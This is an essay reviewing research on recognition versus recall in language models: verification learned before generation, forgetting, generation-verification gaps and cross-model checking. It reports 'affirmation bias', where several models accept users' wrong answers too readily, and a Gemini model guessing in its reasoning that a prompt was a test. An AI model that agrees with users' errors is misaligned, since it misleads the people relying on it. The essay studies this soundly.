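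The researchers favor the third explanation because thinking helped mostly with stored facts and the questions required no chain of reasoning. This evidence is suggestive, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out inference. A model that has not stored a fact about an obscure band probably lacks other facts about the band too, so it has little to reason from.

To study how thinking helps models answer factual questions, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off. They used two sets of 1,000 mostly simple questions, gave each model up to 100 attempts at each question, and counted a question as answered if any attempt was right. Thinking raised the number of questions answered for every model on both sets, and in one case nearly doubled it. More attempts without thinking did not close the gap, which fits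 earlier evidence that a model can store an answer and still fail to generate it after a great many attempts.

The researchers propose two mechanisms, the first of which is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so generating more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. To test this separately from the content of the thinking, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Repeating the phrase worked better than including it once, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On one set, the benefit increased until about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

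In the second mechanism, which they call factual priming, related facts help the model recall the answer. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and showed the rest to the same model with thinking off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts and worked much better than meaningless text of a similar length.

The researchers illustrate factual priming with a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly without thinking when the researchers supplied the facts about the earlier kings. When they supplied meaningless text instead, it named the seventh king. But a list of the first nine kings also helps the model keep count, so this example probably involves some reasoning as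 well as recall.

In *Thinking to recall*, a shorter account of the same work, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) compare factual priming to spreading activation, the theory that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier for a person to retrieve. The comparison seems reasonable as a description of the effect. The process differs in at least one respect, because the model produced its own retrieval cues by writing out the related facts and then using that text as part of its prompt.

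These cues can also be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in its own thinking by searching the web. On one set of questions, final answers were right 41% of the time when all the facts were right and 26% when at least one was wrong. On the other set, they were right 71% and 32% of the time. Harder questions could produce both more wrong facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with a wrong fact still did worse, but the gap was smaller. This is still only a correlation, because an earlier mistake in an attempt may lead to both the wrong fact and the wrong answer.

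Thinking may help with reverse questions by supplying the second cue. A model trying to remember who first played at the Boardwalk could list bands from Manchester, come to Oasis, and then retrieve the Boardwalk in the direction it has learned. Gekhman and colleagues saw candidate answers in the models' thinking. This process would closely resemble the one described by generate-recognize theory, with both the search and the check written out as text. But none of these studies tested whether this is why thinking narrows the gap between direct and reverse questions, and the extra computation alone might narrow it.

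### How far the human parallels go

Calderon and colleagues' comparison with the tip-of-the-tongue state fits in one respect. People may find the missing word by thinking of related things, much as thinking helps models recover stored facts. WikiProfile only records whether answers are right, so it doesn't test whether models, like people, are sure that they know the answer or remember part of it. A model that confidently names the wrong band and one that almost has the right name both count as failing to recall the fact.

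They also compare the multiple-choice results to the feeling of knowing, but the match is looser than they suggest. A feeling of knowing is a prediction about a later recognition test. The models in WikiProfile took the test without making a prediction, so their success on reverse questions is comparable to recognition itself. To test for a feeling of knowing, researchers could ask a model that has just failed to name the band how likely it is to pick the right one from four choices, and then show it the choices. If its predictions were higher for questions it then got right than for those it got wrong, the parallel would have some support.

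## How training changes recognition and recall in language models

Calderon and colleagues tested finished models, and nobody outside the companies that built them knows how often each fact appeared in the training text. Researchers have to control what a model learns to see when it starts to recognize a fact and how long it continues to. Davidson and colleagues taught invented facts to eight open models and tracked generation and verification as the models learned the facts, then trained on other material, then learned revised versions of the facts.

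### Teaching invented facts

The experiment used 150 facts, 25 each about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten wordings and contained none of the test questions. The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3), each in a version with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

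After every pass through the training text, the researchers asked each model what cures Blue Striped Axzazari and whether Hoibalbali does. They asked the second question in two ways, whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model that tended to agree would not benefit. To test whether the models could reject a wrong answer, they asked whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease, such as malaria. These questions also served as controls, as did questions such as which disease penicillin cures, where an invented answer counted as wrong. Control scores changed little during training, so the models had not begun to connect Hoibalbali with diseases in general.

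Malaria is an easy wrong answer to reject because it is a real disease, so a model could pass by accepting any pairing of two invented names, without knowing which drug goes with which disease. Davidson and colleagues left such pairings out of the rejection tests because they thought there was no definite answer to whether an imaginary drug cures a different imaginary disease. Without those pairings, some of the early success at verification may reflect only familiarity with the names, as Mandler's account of word pairs would predict.

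There were also few facts, and the models learned them after pretraining, from short, clean sentences. Models learn most real facts during pretraining, from longer and messier text. Finally, the prompts included an instruction to reason before answering. A model could use the two names in a verification question as cues, write out the training sentence and check the answer against it, so a high score does not show that the model answered without retrieval.

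### Verification comes first

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, the models could verify the facts well above chance but generate almost none of them. The gap shrank as generation caught up, faster in the larger models. In Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, the gap never closed. Training loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, did not reveal the gap, because it could fall steadily while the gap opened and closed.

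Davidson and colleagues conclude that each ability requires a minimum amount of exposure to a fact, and that verification requires less. A model can therefore have too little exposure for either ability, enough for verification only, or enough for both. They suggest that an earlier study found no gap on common factual questions because the model already knew those facts well enough to do both.

Orhan (2023) found earlier evidence for the same order in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*. Orhan trained 19 models on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, showing each sentence one to three times. In the recognition test, a model was right if it predicted the studied sentence better than a new one. One exposure was generally enough for nearly perfect accuracy. Accuracy stayed very high even when the new sentence differed from the studied one by a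 single word, such as "duty" for "obligation", so the models recognized more than the topic. In the recall test, the model saw the first half of a sentence and had to complete it. No model came close to perfect recall after one exposure, but most did after three.

Orhan scored recognition by comparing probabilities, much as the classifier in Kalai and colleagues' theorem does, rather than by asking the models whether they had seen a sentence. The recall test was strict because it scored models on reproducing half a sentence word for word. Davidson and colleagues' experiments also use the models' own yes/no replies, and their generation test requires only a short answer.

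Neither study shows that the two abilities depend on different processes. Suppose that training only increases d', the strength of the evidence for the right answer. If verification is an unbiased yes/no judgment and generation amounts to a choice among 1,000 possible answers, the formulas from signal detection theory give:

| d' | Verification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 5% |
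| 3 | 93% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% |

From top to bottom, the table's rows cover all three regimes, and verification is well ahead in the middle rows. A single memory that grows steadily stronger would therefore produce the same order of learning. The choice of 1,000 answers is arbitrary, but any large number gives the same pattern.

### What later training erases

After the models had learned the invented facts, Davidson and colleagues trained them on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually and levelled off at a higher score. That score was higher for larger models and for models trained longer on the invented facts. The models also became steadily worse at predicting the original training sentences. This decline closely tracked the loss of generation but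 did not predict verification performance.

The table, read from bottom to top, also predicts this. If d' falls from 5 to 3, generation drops from 95% to 41%, while verification drops by only six percentage points.

Orhan saw a similar difference after training one of the models, GPT-J, further on news articles. Recall of the blog sentences fell steeply within about ten parameter updates and then more slowly, though some sentences survived 100,000 updates. Recognition mostly persisted. The contrast was sharpest for sequences of random words. After about ten updates, the model could complete them no better than chance, but it still predicted them better than random sequences it had never seen. How well recognition survived depended on the distractors, however. Recognition of the random sequences fell sharply when they were compared with new, ordinary sentences, because training on news makes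 ordinary sentences more probable.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, looked for what remains of a fact when a model can no longer answer any questions about it. They trained a small Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the model ended up answering 1% of the questions about the first 19 facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

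A follow-up experiment showed that the difference came from how the later facts were taught. When the model learned later facts from varied examples, it retained an earlier fact about equally well whether it had first learned that fact from varied examples (44%) or from repetition (48%). In 54 cases in the main experiment, repetition left the model unable to answer any question about a fact. In these cases, a plain statement of the fact typically kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. The model therefore retained something of the fact, but the statement's higher probability doesn't guarantee that the model would say yes if asked whether it was true.

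A model can fail to recall a fact it still stores because other answers have become more likely. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model two sets of invented biographies, then trained it on new ones whose answers overlapped with only one of the old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those biographies again, and then slowly declined. Since recall partly recovered, the model must have retained the facts through the collapse.

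Palit and colleagues reproduced the effect in a much simpler network. Learning the new facts pushes the network's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which raises the scores of the new answers on every question. For example, suppose that on a question about France, "Paris" scores 5, "London" 3 and an irrelevant new answer 4. If new answers gain 3 points, the irrelevant one scores highest with 7, but "Paris" still scores higher than "London". At the worst point of the collapse, for most of the hidden facts, the simple network still ranked the right answer first among the answers in that answer's half of the vocabulary.

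A model should therefore be able to answer a multiple-choice question with options from that half even when it fails the open question. In this explanation, the model fails the open question because it favors irrelevant answers over the right one, not because a search fails, and a list of choices helps by excluding those irrelevant answers. A yes/no question has no such list, and Palit and colleagues did not test verification, so it is less clear that the same mechanism helps there.

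### Forgetting in people

People's recognition usually outlasts their recall too. *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education* (Conway, Cohen and Stanhope, 1991) describes a 1975 study in which Harry Bahrick and two colleagues tested 392 high school graduates on their classmates. For 15 years after graduation, the graduates recognized names and faces with about 90% accuracy, while their recall of the names declined steadily. As in the table, when a recognition score starts near its maximum, the memory can weaken considerably before the score drops.

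Conway and colleagues found a smaller difference between recognition and recall when recognition started lower. They tested 373 former students of a psychology course between three months and ten years after it ended. In the recognition test, the students judged whether names and concepts had appeared in the course. In the recall test, they filled in a missing name or concept from its first letter, as in "E___ was an early German psychologist who studied the learning of nonsense syllables". Scores on both tests fell for the first three or four years, then stayed roughly level and above chance. The d' for recognition was 2.20 soon after the course and 0.85 at the longest intervals.

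On average, the students recognized 71% of the concepts and recalled 32%. Correcting for guessing lowers the recognition figure to 42%, which removes most of its apparent advantage over recall. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different concepts and the first-letter cue made recall easier.

The curves for people and models are more alike in shape than in cause. A language model's parameters do not change between rounds of training, so it forgets nothing during that time. In the experiments on models, all the forgetting came from learning something else.

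### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control the training of commercial models, so they looked for facts that probably differed in how often they appeared in the training data. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about events from 2002 to 2024: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many publications report; scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer do; and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery, which hardly anyone mentions after the draw. Each fact had one open question and two verification questions, one with the right value and one with a wrong value. The wrong values were close, with index values off by up to 2% and basketball scores by up to ten points, for example, so these tests don't share the weakness of the malaria question.

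The three regimes appeared in the expected order. Models tended to be able to both recall and verify answers about recent events, but for older events they could often only verify the answer or do neither. Both abilities were strong from an earlier year onward for more widely reported topics, but models never fully reached that level on lottery numbers. However, topic and year only roughly indicate how much exposure a model had to a fact in training, and wrong values are harder to reject for some topics than for others.

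The average scores on the three topics, with the models set to little thinking, were:

| Model | Generation | Accepts right value | Rejects wrong value | Balanced accuracy | After the guessing correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | −22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 66% |
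| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 34% |

The last column applies the usual guessing correction to balanced accuracy. For every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, the corrected score is within four points of the generation score. On average, then, these models were almost no better at verification than at generation after correcting for guessing.

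Davidson and colleagues report that the gap is wider in smaller models, rising from 28 points in GPT-5.4 to 33 in GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31 in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The same arithmetic accounts for most of this. If a model has learned a share k of the facts and answers at random on the rest, it will generate a share k correctly and verify a share (1 + k)/2 correctly. The gap is therefore (1 − k)/2, which grows as k falls. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, this formula predicts a gap of 32 points, compared with the reported 31.

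The correction assumes that knowledge is all-or-nothing, which is more plausible here than usual. GPT-5.4's verification scores correspond to a d' of about 1.3. At that d', it would pick the right value from 1,000 only about 3% of the time, but it generated the right value 45% of the time. It probably knew some of the facts very well and others hardly at all. Measured by d', generation would even be better than verification, as recall was better than recognition when Freund, Brelsford and Atkinson tested students on digits.

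Some models also refused to answer open questions they were likely to get wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on lottery numbers, and GPT-5.4 Nano refused most questions about the less widely reported topics. No model refused a verification question, so refusals lowered some generation scores without affecting verification scores.

### The tendency to say yes

GPT-5.4 accepted 82% of the right values but rejected only 64% of the wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues call the difference between these two rates affirmation bias. It was 18 to 20 percentage points in all three GPT models. Among the Gemini models, it was absent in the largest but reached 14 points in Flash and 22 in Flash Lite. The biased models are therefore more likely to accept a user's answer when it is wrong than to reject it when it is right.

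More thinking made the bias worse in the GPT models. Raising the thinking setting from low to medium made GPT-5.4 Mini accept 91% of right values instead of 71%, but reject only 43% of wrong ones instead of 54%. Its d' rose from about 0.7 to 1.2, so it became better at telling right from wrong, but it also became more likely to accept values, right or wrong, which offset much of the improvement. In Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the bias disappeared, mainly because the model accepted fewer right values.

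Davidson and colleagues compared a little thinking with somewhat more, and generation barely changed in any model. Gekhman and colleagues found large benefits from thinking, but they compared it with no thinking at all. Exact scores and prices may also have few related facts that could help a model recall them.

Some of the models' written reasoning shows how they judge a statement when they remember nothing about it. Asked about the lottery numbers for one day in 2002, Gemini 3.1 Pro once assumed the statement was accurate because statements in such prompts often are. Another time, it decided that numbers from so long ago were probably "a fabricated test of hallucination or accuracy". In both cases it was guessing what the tester had done.

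### An argument about a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues illustrate what verification can add with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about the score of a 2013 game, and Alice is right. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 generated the right score 50% of the time, accepted right scores 80% of the time, and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, or 34 points above chance, which becomes 68% after the guessing correction. This is well above the 50% for generation, so verification had an advantage on these games that is not visible in the averages. On the researchers' own corrected score, which is not rescaled, verification would be lower than generation, at 34% against 50%.

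If Alice and Bob each ask the model to verify their own score, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts only Alice's score | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| It accepts both | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| It rejects both | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |
| It accepts only Bob's score | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |

These match the probabilities that Davidson and colleagues report, including a 70% chance that Alice wins. Multiplying the rates assumes that the model's two replies are independent, but they may not be. A model inclined to say yes about a particular game may accept both scores, and one that remembers the game will judge both correctly. Without that assumption, the acceptance and rejection rates show only that Alice's chance is between 68% and 80% and Bob's is between zero and 12%.

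If Alice and Bob toss a coin whenever the model accepts both scores or neither, Alice wins 84% of the time, whether or not the replies are independent, because her chance of winning always exceeds Bob's by 80% − 12% = 68 percentage points.

Asking the model for the score directly works better than the coin flip to which Davidson and colleagues compare it. A wrong score from the model will rarely match Bob's, so Alice wins half the arguments outright and Bob wins almost none. If a coin toss settles the rest, Alice wins about 75% of the time. Verification still does better, but only by about nine percentage points.

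Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that a score is right than agreement between two independent witnesses. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the wrong score for 17% of the games, more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, probably partly because some games are hard for any model.

### When the answer changes

In the last stage of the experiment with invented facts, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence to give a different answer and continued the training. The models soon generated the new answer and almost never the old one, but when asked to verify the answers, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training text, which included the new answer but no statement that the old one was wrong. News of real changes often lacks such a statement too.

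Accepting both answers is reasonable for some facts. For example, one training sentence reads "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali", and a disease can have two cures. The result is more worrying for facts that allow only one answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

A single memory can account for the difference between the formats, because generation depends on which answer is stronger and verification on whether an answer's strength exceeds a threshold. Davidson and colleagues note that designers of knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities, already treated generation and verification as different tasks. Suppose the old answer has an average strength of 3, the new one has an average of 5, and the threshold is 2. The new answer will be stronger 92% of the time, but the model will still accept the old one 84% of the time. A switch in generation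 therefore shows that the new answer has become stronger than the old one, but the old one may be as strong as before.

The researchers looked for the same effect in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash whether a song had held a particular position in a particular week. The wrong candidates were either random songs from the top ten or songs that had held that position one, three or five weeks earlier or later. Both models were worse at rejecting songs from nearby weeks than random ones, especially when the weeks were adjacent. The researchers estimated that the odds of a correct rejection were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks. GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later weeks, while Gemini 3 Flash showed no clear difference.

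Last week's chart is still accurate for that week after a new one comes out, so this is weaker evidence that models retain outdated answers. The models may not reliably link a song to its week, much as a person may remember a word but not which of two lists it was on.

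## Checking supplied answers and checking one's own answers

When Alice and Bob asked a model to settle their argument, Alice had already supplied the right score. In a recognition test, too, the experimenter supplies the right item. A model that chooses among its own answers has no such help, because it cannot choose the right answer unless it has first produced it. If it produces several candidates and picks one,

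P(final answer is right) = P(right answer is among the candidates) × P(model picks it, given that it is there).

In generate-recognize theory, recall requires searching memory for a candidate and then recognizing it as correct. A language model that improves its answers by checking them must likewise sample a correct answer and then recognize it. A recognition test measures only the second step, so a model could be good at verifying supplied answers and still be unable to improve its own because it rarely samples a correct one.

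Taking more samples raises the first factor. If each sample has a 1% chance of being right, 100 independent samples will include a right answer 63% of the time. But more samples also tend to include more wrong answers that could be chosen instead of the right one, which lowers the second factor. With a single candidate, checking can't improve the answer, but it can give the model a reason to withhold it.

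The proportion of wrong candidates differs too. A researcher who supplies the candidates can make half of them wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that when the model supplies its own, that proportion is the model's error rate, so an accurate model can score well just by accepting every candidate.

### Filtering a model's own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement a model can make by filtering its own answers:

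gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

Researchers collected 128 responses to each question from each of 21 base models, which have had only the first stage of training. The models scored their own responses, and the researchers kept the high-scoring ones. On school mathematics problems, most of the medium-sized and large models gained a few percentage points. Qwen-2 72B, for example, went from 82% to about 84%.

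Filtering barely improved accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of them correctly. Keeping its highest-scoring responses to each question raised that by 0.3 points, and keeping those that scored above a fixed threshold lowered it by 0.05 points. None of the 21 models gained as much as one point, and one lost 2.3. Song and colleagues had expected checking to add little, reasoning that whether a model can answer a factual question depends only on whether it learned the fact in training.

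The factual test used only the simplest kind of check, in which the models didn't reason about a response and its score was the probability they gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In mathematics, the results of this check varied between models. Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with it, but gained 1.8 when it reasoned before judging. Qwen-2 7B, however, gained 4.7 points in mathematics with the simple check and only 0.8 on Natural Questions, so the type of check alone doesn't explain the difference between the two subjects.

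A model can have a gap of zero under Song and colleagues' definition and still tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it gets one question right in all 128 responses and another wrong in all 128. If it accepted every response to the first question and rejected every response to the second, its verification would be perfect. Filtering still wouldn't improve accuracy on either question, because neither has both right and wrong responses to choose between. Under the definition that compares verification accuracy with generation accuracy, the same model has a gap of 50 points.

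In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The probes could predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. This prediction is useful for deciding when to trust a model, but it can't help the model choose between two answers to the same question.

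### Right answers that never come up

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how well models distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking for a book's author, a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They chose these question types because the answers are hard to guess.

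Each model gave one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step, and then 1,000 random samples. A judge model from another developer graded them. On 64% of the questions the official answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it. They then scored every candidate in three ways:

- **Likelihood:** the probability that the model would generate the candidate in reply to the question.
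- **Stated judgment:** the probability that the model would call the candidate correct when asked whether it was.
- **Probe:** the output of a classifier that reads the model's hidden states after the question and the candidate.

For each question, they paired every right candidate with every wrong one and counted how often the right one scored higher. This amounts to a series of two-choice tests, so it measures generation and verification on the same scale and needs no threshold. Stated judgment did better than likelihood for all three models on all four kinds of question. This is better evidence of a factual gap between generation and verification than most comparisons provide, because an easier test format can't explain it.

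The probe beat both, scoring on average 40% higher than the best alternative, though the advantage was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a likelihood of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. When asked to judge the candidates, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, at 98%. Only the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

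Even so, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 47%. With a threshold of 50%, it would have rejected every candidate, including the correct ones. Ranking, like choosing from a list, only involves comparing the candidates with each other.

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers checked 540 answers that the judge model had rejected and found none that were right, so overly strict grading is unlikely to explain this. Yet on 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the official answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7% when they counted only questions with no right sample and an official answer whose likelihood was below 1%.

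### Putting numbers on the two factors

Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose a final answer. Their averages across the three models fill in the product:

| Candidates and method of choosing | Right answer present | Picked if present | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 21.2% | 100% | 21.2% |
| 1,000 samples, probe chooses | 44.3% | 53.5% | 23.7% |
| Same samples with the right answer added, probe chooses | 100% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
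| 1,000 samples, perfect choice | 44.3% | 100% | 44.3% |

The study reports the final accuracies, and the other columns are calculated from them. Drawing 1,000 samples instead of a single greedy answer more than doubled the chance that a right answer was present. But when one was present, the probe picked it only about half the time, so accuracy rose by just 2.5 points. Choosing the most likely sample, which requires no checking, gave 22.3% accuracy.

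Supplying the missing answers raised accuracy by another 8.3 points. On the questions where the model had produced no right answer, the probe picked the supplied answer only about 15% of the time. Always picking a right answer when the existing samples contained one would have added 20.6 points. For these models, then, failing to pick a right answer that they had produced lowered accuracy more than failing to produce one that the probe would have picked.

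That comparison probably overstates what a better checker could achieve. Some right answers among 1,000 samples will be lucky guesses, and a checker that relies on the model's knowledge has no basis for preferring them. Gekhman and colleagues suggest this may be why the probe falls so far short of perfect selection.

The measured benefit of checking depends heavily on the baseline. Gekhman and colleagues found a large gap between the probe's choice and a random sample (13.3%), 10.4 points, using roughly the comparison that Song and colleagues make. But choosing by likelihood accounts for nine of those points, so much of the apparent benefit came from removing improbable answers that random sampling had introduced.

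### A probe is not the model's own judgment

The probe is a separate classifier that the researchers trained on 2,000 questions the model had answered correctly. For each question, they gave the probe the model's answer and a wrong one, so it had to learn what distinguishes two answers to the same question. The test used different questions. The probe's success shows only that the hidden states contain useful information. It doesn't show that the model can use this information when someone asks whether an answer is correct, because none of the accuracies in the table comes from asking the model which answer is right.

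A probe on a language model's hidden states can be much more accurate than the model's own replies. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 model that answered yes on all 1,200 trials of a validity test. The correct answer was no on half the trials, so the model's balanced accuracy was 50%, and its replies would have been useless to anyone using it as a checker. A probe on the same model's hidden states was right on 90% of the trials.

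Probes can also pick up cues that have little to do with the question. In the same study, a probe given a candidate without the premise it depended on scored 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the premise, it scored 0.96. Much of what the probe detected was how plausible the candidate looked by itself. Gekhman and colleagues' design limits this problem because their wrong candidates were mostly answers that were plausible to the model itself.

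### Why filtering failed on factual questions

Davidson and colleagues explain the Natural Questions result differently. They suggest that the models had already passed the stage at which they could verify these facts but not generate them.

This fits the 41% of answers that Qwen-2 72B got right. It fits the 59% that it got wrong less well, since a model that knew those facts well should have produced them. Perhaps the model had seen most of these facts too rarely even to verify them, but then there would be very few facts that it could verify but not produce. The smallest Qwen-2 model answered 7% of the questions correctly and the largest 41%. If larger models learn facts in the same order as smaller ones, at least one of the models should have been able to verify some facts that it could not produce, yet no model showed a gap of even one point.

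Another possibility is that a model's own candidate answers give it no new retrieval cue. This is an inference from Tulving and Thomson's work on human memory, and neither Song and colleagues nor Davidson and colleagues propose it. When a user suggests Oasis to a model that could not name the band, the name gives the model a second cue for retrieving the link to the Boardwalk. If the model had already retrieved Oasis from the question, seeing the name again may add nothing. If it confidently gave the wrong band, the association that produced that answer is likely to make it look right when the model checks it.

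Read literally, this explanation can't be correct, because a model in a fresh conversation has no record of which answers it produced. The text "Is it Oasis?" is the same whether the name came from a user or from one of the model's samples, so the model's judgment will be the same. Self-generated candidates differ in that they are mostly answers the model is likely to give. The explanation is therefore best understood as a claim about likelihood: once we know how likely a model is to give an answer, we learn little more from its verdict on that answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that stated judgment beats likelihood, which counts against a strong version of this claim. But their comparison included the supplied official answers, which may have contributed much of the advantage.

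Two features of the test on Natural Questions could also have hidden a gap. Song and colleagues sampled less randomly than Gekhman and colleagues did, so there may often have been little variety among the answers to filter. They also counted a response as right only if it matched a listed answer. In *Inside-Out*, exact matching identified only 19% to 40% of the right answers, because the models worded them in many ways. If a model keeps a correct answer whose wording isn't listed, this grading counts it as a checking error.

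An experiment could separate the two explanations by combining methods from these studies. Researchers would teach a model invented facts, as Davidson and colleagues did, and test it after every pass through the training text. At each test they would:

1. Sample many answers to each question and record how likely the model was to give each one.
2. Ask the model, in fresh conversations, to verify every distinct answer, plus the right one if it never came up.
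3. Measure how much filtering improves the sampled answers, and how well the verdicts separate right from wrong answers that were about equally likely.

If Davidson and colleagues are right, filtering should help during the intermediate stage and stop helping once the model generates the facts reliably. If the model's own candidates give it no new cue, filtering should do little better at any stage than choosing the likeliest answer, even while the model accepts right answers that it rarely or never produces. Davidson and colleagues have the facts and trained models needed to test this, but they leave choosing among several samples for separate study.

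### Checking another model's answers

When one model checks another's answers, those answers don't come from the checker's own preferences. Song and colleagues varied the generator and the checker separately within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. They found that the gains from checking grew with the size of the checker and shrank with the size of the generator. Having a small model check a large one did not always help.

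Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems to find out whether it matters how closely the two models are related. They measured verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. If p is that accuracy, h the checker's hit rate and f its false alarm rate,

verifier gain = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f) − p.

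Suppose the generator is right half the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. If it also accepts 30% of wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the gain is only 10 points.

Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Among pairs from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar.

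Unrelated checkers may have an advantage partly because a strong model is a stronger generator than the average model from another family, which leaves it less to gain from checking itself. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises accuracy among accepted answers by 25 points if the generator is right 50% of the time, but by only six if it is right 90% of the time. This can't explain the false alarms, because their rate doesn't depend directly on the generator's accuracy, though stronger generators may also make more convincing errors.

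Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain so little from checking themselves: they already do it while answering. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model's check always catches the same 80% of its errors, repeating it would catch none of the remaining errors, while an independent check of the same quality would catch 80% of them.

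*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared a model that judged its own candidates with the consensus of models from other families. The consensus chose better on all seven sets of problems when DeepSeek-V3.2 was the generator, and the same advantage had appeared earlier with a Qwen3 model. The result is useful in practice, but the comparison was between several opinions and one, so the advantage could come from the number of models as well as from their independence.

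A different model may be a less independent checker of facts than it seems. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models from different developers were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If two such models each answer half the questions correctly, each correctly answers only a fifth of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with half if their errors were unrelated. A checker can sometimes reject a wrong answer without being able to produce the right one, but it is often missing the same facts as the model it is checking.

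Lu and colleagues found smaller gains on tests of knowledge than on logic puzzles and mathematics. Like Song and colleagues, they conclude that checking a fact takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. However, their knowledge tests were mostly multiple-choice exams in science and social science, so they measured more than recall of single facts.

### Why a stronger model's errors are harder to recognize

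Gains are smaller with strong generators partly because a generator with 95% accuracy leaves at most five points to gain. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, avoided this problem by measuring the share of wrong answers that checkers rejected. They used 15 models as both generators and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators became stronger, checkers rejected a far smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of their right ones.

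Strong models' errors are probably harder to catch because they are more convincing, rather than because these models fail mainly on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty mainly affected how often checkers accepted right answers, and had no clear relation to how often they rejected wrong ones.

Signal detection theory suggests why a better generator's errors are harder to catch. A generator gives the answer for which it has the strongest evidence, and a better generator eliminates more of the obviously wrong candidates. Asked for the capital of France, a weak model might answer "banana", while a stronger model that is still wrong might answer "London". A checker that learned from similar text is more likely to accept London. On this account, improving the generator moves its wrong answers closer to the right ones on the checker's scale, which lowers d' even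 though the checker hasn't changed.

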